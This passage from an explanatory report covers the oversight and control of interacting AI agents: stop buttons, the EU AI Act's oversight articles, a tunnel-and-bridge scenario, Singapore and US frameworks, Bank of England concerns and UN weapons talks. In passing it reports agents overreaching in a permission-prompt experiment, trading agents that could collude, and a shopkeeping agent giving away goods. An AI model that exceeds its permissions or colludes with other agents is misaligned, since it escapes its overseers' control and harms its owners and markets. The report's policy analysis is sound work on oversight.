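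Undeclared agents escape controls that depend on declaration, but not controls on the resource they want to use. An exchange applies a price band to every order, whoever sent it, and a warehouse can refuse any entry based on an outdated number. The safest design therefore applies the strictest limits to everyone by default and relaxes them for agents that identify themselves. A website might allow 10 requests a minute from anyone and 1,000 from a registered agent. Someone who wanted 1,000 without registering would have to run 100 false accounts, which is possible but costs money and is easier to spot.

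Honest people who prefer not to identify themselves also get the slow service, and if false accounts become common, website operators may ask all visitors to prove who they are.

### A network without an owner

American shares trade on many competing exchanges with no single owner, and a price band works because all of them apply the same one under a joint plan. That took a regulator with authority over every exchange. The internet has no single owner either, but there is no such regulator for agents, so nobody can install a circuit breaker for all of it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that even the EU's AI Act mostly attaches its duties to individual systems and models.

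Website security offers a closer precedent. A website proves its identity with a certificate from one of many issuers, and a careless issuer can give a criminal a certificate for somebody else's site. Under a scheme called Certificate Transparency, issuers enter certificates in public logs that anyone can check. This worked without anyone owning the web because the makers of the main browsers began to reject certificates without proof of logging, and few websites can do without those browsers' users.

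*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* mentions such logs as one model for records of agents' exchanges. The payment companies, cloud providers and large marketplaces that most agents need would fill the role of the browser makers, and they could require an identifier or a spending limit before dealing with an agent. This would give a handful of companies a lot of power, and agents that need none of them would not be bound by these requirements.

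### When stopping does harm

A stop leaves everything in its current state, which may be a bad one. Two aircraft on a collision course can't pause, and a vaccine box warms up while the depot's agent is switched off. When Knight stopped trading, it still held billions of dollars of unwanted shares, which it had to sell at a loss.

The prospect of a stop can also change how people behave. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and ended trading for the day if it fell 7%. The market closed early on the first day of the rule and again three days later, when it reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening after the pause. Investors who expected the market to close had good reason to sell while they could. The regulator suspended the rule after four days.

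These cases are much stronger reasons to plan how to stop than to avoid stopping. An operator can first block new tasks, then let the agents finish any that would be dangerous to leave half done, and hand the rest to named people. The operator has to sort the tasks in advance, since nobody will have time during an emergency. The two limits in China were very close together, and a wider gap would have given a nervous market more room to recover.

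False alarms also cost money. If stopping a group of agents costs £10,000 and the harm it might prevent is £1 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of that harm is above 1%. The OpenAI staff who traced the alert in June had to make this kind of judgement. On those numbers, a supervisor who does her job well may stop the agents unnecessarily up to 99 times for each time she prevents the harm. Few managers would praise that record, so an organisation that wants its people to use the stop button has to tell them beforehand how many false alarms it will accept.

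## What do laws and international rules require?

Companies that use AI agents have mostly been free to decide whether to install a stop button and who may press it. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require some AI systems to have a stop button and people able to use it. Singapore and the United States have so far preferred advice and voluntary standards. The countries discussing autonomous weapons have agreed to work on a text for two more years.

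In December 2026, the main instruments stood as follows:

| Instrument | Binding or voluntary? | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, oversight duties | Binding, but the duties have not started | Each high-risk AI system |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | An organisation's own agents, singly and together |
| US standards work on agents | Voluntary, in development | Agents' security, identity and ability to work together |
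| Bank of England statements on trading agents | Neither; they show what the regulator is considering | The market as a whole |
| Existing laws of war | Binding | Each side's attacks |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No instrument yet | Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves |

### What Article 14 asks for

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and managing road traffic, and AI that keeps products such as lifts and medical devices safe. The company that develops a system and puts it on the market is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer.

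Article 14 is mainly an instruction to the provider, who has to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official web copy of the amended text, lists what the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
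- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These powers put a person on the loop, because the system can act unless she prevents it. The Act puts people in the loop only when a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have each confirmed it. There is an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm but EU or national law can treat the second check as disproportionate.

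Article 26 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that assigns oversight to a trainee who needs permission to stop the system would break this rule, even if the stop button works. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

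These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the sensitive purposes and a year later for the products, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes and from 2 August 2028 for the products. A system already on the market by its date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives suppliers some reason to sell early.

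### A tunnel and a bridge

Suppose a city has a tunnel and a bridge across a river, run by different firms. Each firm has bought an AI safety system from a different supplier. Both systems are high-risk because they manage road traffic, and both comply fully with the Act.

Each crossing can carry 60 cars a minute, and 100 cars a minute arrive to cross. One morning a lorry catches fire in the tunnel, and the tunnel's system rightly closes it. All 100 cars a minute then drive onto the bridge, but only 60 a minute leave it, so the number on the bridge grows by 40 a minute. The bridge has room for another 200, so after five minutes it reaches its weight limit, and its system rightly closes it too. An ambulance arrives and cannot cross, and the patient dies.

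Under Article 14, each control room has a trained overseer and a stop button, but both systems have already stopped, each in a state that is safe for its own structure. The overseer at the bridge could override the closure if she knew about the ambulance, but she has been trained not to add vehicles to an overloaded bridge. It would have been better to admit only 60 cars a minute to the bridge from the moment the tunnel closed, five minutes earlier, because the bridge would then never have filled up.

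Some other provisions of the Act come closer to covering the joint outcome:

- Article 9 makes each provider identify the reasonably foreseeable risks of its own system. The bridge's supplier could have foreseen that the tunnel would sometimes close.
- Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with other systems. But the tunnel's system made no error.
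- Article 72 makes providers monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems.

Article 72 fits best, but it works after the systems are in use, and it doesn't oblige the tunnel's operator to share its data with the bridge's supplier. After the death, both suppliers might have to report a serious incident, since the Act counts harm that a system causes indirectly. An authority that received both reports could connect them and order changes. The Act could therefore help to prevent a second such death, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to test the two systems together before the first. (A road authority might have to do so under national law.)

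The international collision regulations for ships show how a rule could govern the interaction. When two motor vessels are on crossing courses, the one with the other on its right must keep out of the way, and the other must normally hold its course and speed. This binding rule gives each ship a duty without requiring either captain to know anything about the other's engine. A similar rule for the river could require that whenever one crossing closes, the other limit entry to what it can carry.

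### Ben Green's objection

Requiring human oversight may do less good than it seems, even for a single system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee governments' algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as telling good recommendations from bad ones. He also argues that, by seeming to provide a human safeguard, the policies legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms that governments might otherwise have had to justify or give up. The agency and the supplier can also blame the overseeing official when something goes wrong.

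An invented example illustrates the second argument. Suppose a benefits office handles 1,000 claims. Its caseworkers alone would wrongly refuse 50. A program alone would wrongly refuse 100, and an overseer would correct 30 of these errors, leaving 70. If the office was going to use the program anyway, the overseer spares 30 people. If it adopted the program only because the law required an overseer, 20 more people are wrongly refused than before. Green's argument is strongest where oversight determines whether a program is adopted, and it's hard to know how often that happens.

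Green would replace human oversight with "institutional" oversight. An agency would first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The AI Act partly addresses his concern. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy, so the overseer isn't meant to make up for a bad program alone. Public bodies must also describe their oversight measures in an assessment before they first use most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list of purposes. But describing a measure is much easier than showing that it works, and public approval isn't required.

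Later evidence mostly supports his doubts about overseers. In an experiment by the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Yan's experiment with permission prompts is also discouraging, though its overseers did block a good part of the overreach. A safeguard that stops half of the harmful actions is still useful, as long as people don't assume it stops them all.

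Others have concluded that the law should set stricter requirements for oversight. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) found that the draft Act put little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. The final Article 26 at least requires overseers to have competence and authority. The legal scholar Johann Laux (2023) goes further and recommends that institutions treat overseers with some distrust, because they may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Overseers would have to give reasons, serve for limited periods and make some decisions jointly. These are good measures against lazy or biased overseers, but they wouldn't have helped at the river, where both overseers could have explained their decisions very well.

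### A law written before agents

AI agents widen the gaps in the EU AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. For instance, the Act would not normally require a person to oversee two agents that set the price of a book.

In one example, Anthropic let its model Claude run a vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. It also proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An improved version with a second agent as its "CEO" did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

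The losses were trivial, but the difference between the two offices is a problem for a law that requires a provider to assess a system before selling it. The Act is written as if a system has clear boundaries when somebody starts using it, its risks stay fairly stable, and it's clear which firm does what. An agent that acquires new tools and new customers can undermine all three assumptions without anyone changing the model.

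Gardhouse and colleagues find several more weaknesses:

- The Act measures performance by accuracy, consistency and robustness, which suit a program that classifies pictures better than an agent that carries out a long task.
- It pays little attention to people who deliberately misuse agents, although a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models says much more about this.
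- It does little to protect personal information that an agent carries from one part of someone's life to another, or to ensure that agents treat people fairly and that their benefits are widely shared.
- Its oversight duties fit poorly with systems whose purpose is to work largely without people.
- Enforcement is split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, which could delay action, and the authorities may lack the money and expertise to do the job.

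They also describe a "many hands" problem, in which one company trains the model, another builds the agent and a third uses it, and each depends on what the others disclose. The problem gets worse when agents from different firms interact, because the three companies behind one agent at least have contracts with one another, whereas the bridge's supplier may never have heard of the tunnel's supplier.

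Not every agent needs the human oversight that Article 14 requires. A vending machine, for example, would have to be very profitable to cover the cost of a compulsory overseer. But regulators need to watch what happens after agents start dealing with customers and other agents, because a check before sale can't determine that.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. It asks them to:

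- assess the risks in advance, and limit what each agent can reach and do;
- make particular people accountable, with human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action;
- test agents before use and monitor them afterwards;
- give users the information and training to use agents responsibly.

The framework is more specific than Article 14 in two useful ways. It recommends checking periodically whether human oversight still works, which would provide some of the evidence Green wanted. It also recommends testing agents together as well as individually, because they may compete or pass on errors in ways that individual tests would not reveal. An organisation can test its own agents together, but it needs another firm's agreement to include that firm's agents, and voluntary guidance gives the other firm no particular reason to agree.

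The American approach relies on technical standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. The initiative aims to support industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST has also asked for comments on how to identify agents and manage their permissions.

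These standards would be voluntary too, but a large buyer can make them compulsory for its suppliers by writing them into contracts, as often happens with computer security standards. Standards may also help more with interactions than a law like Article 14, because two agents can hardly exchange a warning unless they use the same format. If the tunnel and the bridge had shared a standard message for "closed", the bridge's supplier could have used it at very little cost, though somebody would still have had to decide how the bridge should respond to the message.

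### Trading agents

Financial supervisors have considered the combined effects of interacting systems for longer than most regulators. EU law already requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, but this gives each firm control over only its own systems.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told central bankers in a June 2026 speech that AI agents could make markets more volatile if they respond in similar ways to the same triggers (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She said supervisors therefore have to ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. She raised the possibility of safeguards that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. She also doubted that firms could realistically keep a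 person in the loop for everything their agents do.

She also mentioned building public goals into agents' objectives. Suppose an agent can earn £100 by selling quickly or £80 by selling slowly. If its objective subtracts £30 for disturbing the price, the quick sale counts as only £70, so the agent sells slowly. But its owner then earns £20 less than a rival whose agent has no such deduction. Firms would be unlikely to adopt this voluntarily, and a regulator that made it compulsory would have to decide how much a disturbance costs.

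The Bank of England is still studying, through simulated markets, which features of AI agents make them herd. It is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said in November that trading agents could collude and could threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

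That month the committee warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each agent does what its owner intended. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) says the committee believes there is still only limited use of such agents in the most important financial functions, and wants safeguards to grow as agents get more authority. It also reports a survey of financial firms that the Bank and another regulator published in October. Among firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

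A period of study looks reasonable given these figures, but they are shares of firms, not of trades. One very large firm among the 2% could affect a market more than dozens of small ones among the 80%.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has made the clearest call for human control. Sabah's *BoE'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report, quotes him as telling Politico in November that AI needs to be under human control. He said that legislators should set its limits, a task he compared to bringing up children. He wasn't warning about trading agents, however, and his August letter to the G20 finance ministers was mainly about cyberattacks, according to Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks*. He also asked for better reporting of AI incidents, as LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* describes.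 That would probably do more to improve the outcomes that different firms' systems produce together, if somebody compares the firms' reports.

### Two more years of talks on weapons

The UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In September 2026, their group of experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that campaigners then asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

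The review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November without adopting a new rule on human control. The states agreed to continue working on the issue and gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

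The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report drawing on *The Guardian*, says that over 100 states favoured a treaty, while Russia dragged out the talks and the United States opposed binding rules. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a vote in a UN General Assembly committee, which decides by majority. Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines in the 1990s, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

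The existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These binding rules concern what each side does to people and provide little guidance on how one side's machines should behave towards the other's.

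The talks have a similar focus. The reported terms of the new mandate don't cover what happens when two autonomous weapons meet. The Red Cross's proposal to prohibit *unpredictable* autonomous weapons might apply to some of these encounters. A drone system may be predictable against soldiers and tanks but not against an enemy's drones. If the prohibition depended on how an army uses a weapon as well as on its design, the same system could be lawful in one place but unlawful at a border where both sides have drones. A commander would then need to know whether the other side had drones before switching the system on. This is a sensible requirement, but the information is difficult to get.

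Enemies have sometimes agreed on rules for encounters between their forces. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement on incidents at sea, which required their warships to keep clear of each other and not practise attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Neither navy had to give up its weapons or reveal its secrets. Two countries with drones along a shared border could similarly agree that neither system will launch more than ten drones in response to anything it detects, although each country would have to trust that the other had installed the limit.
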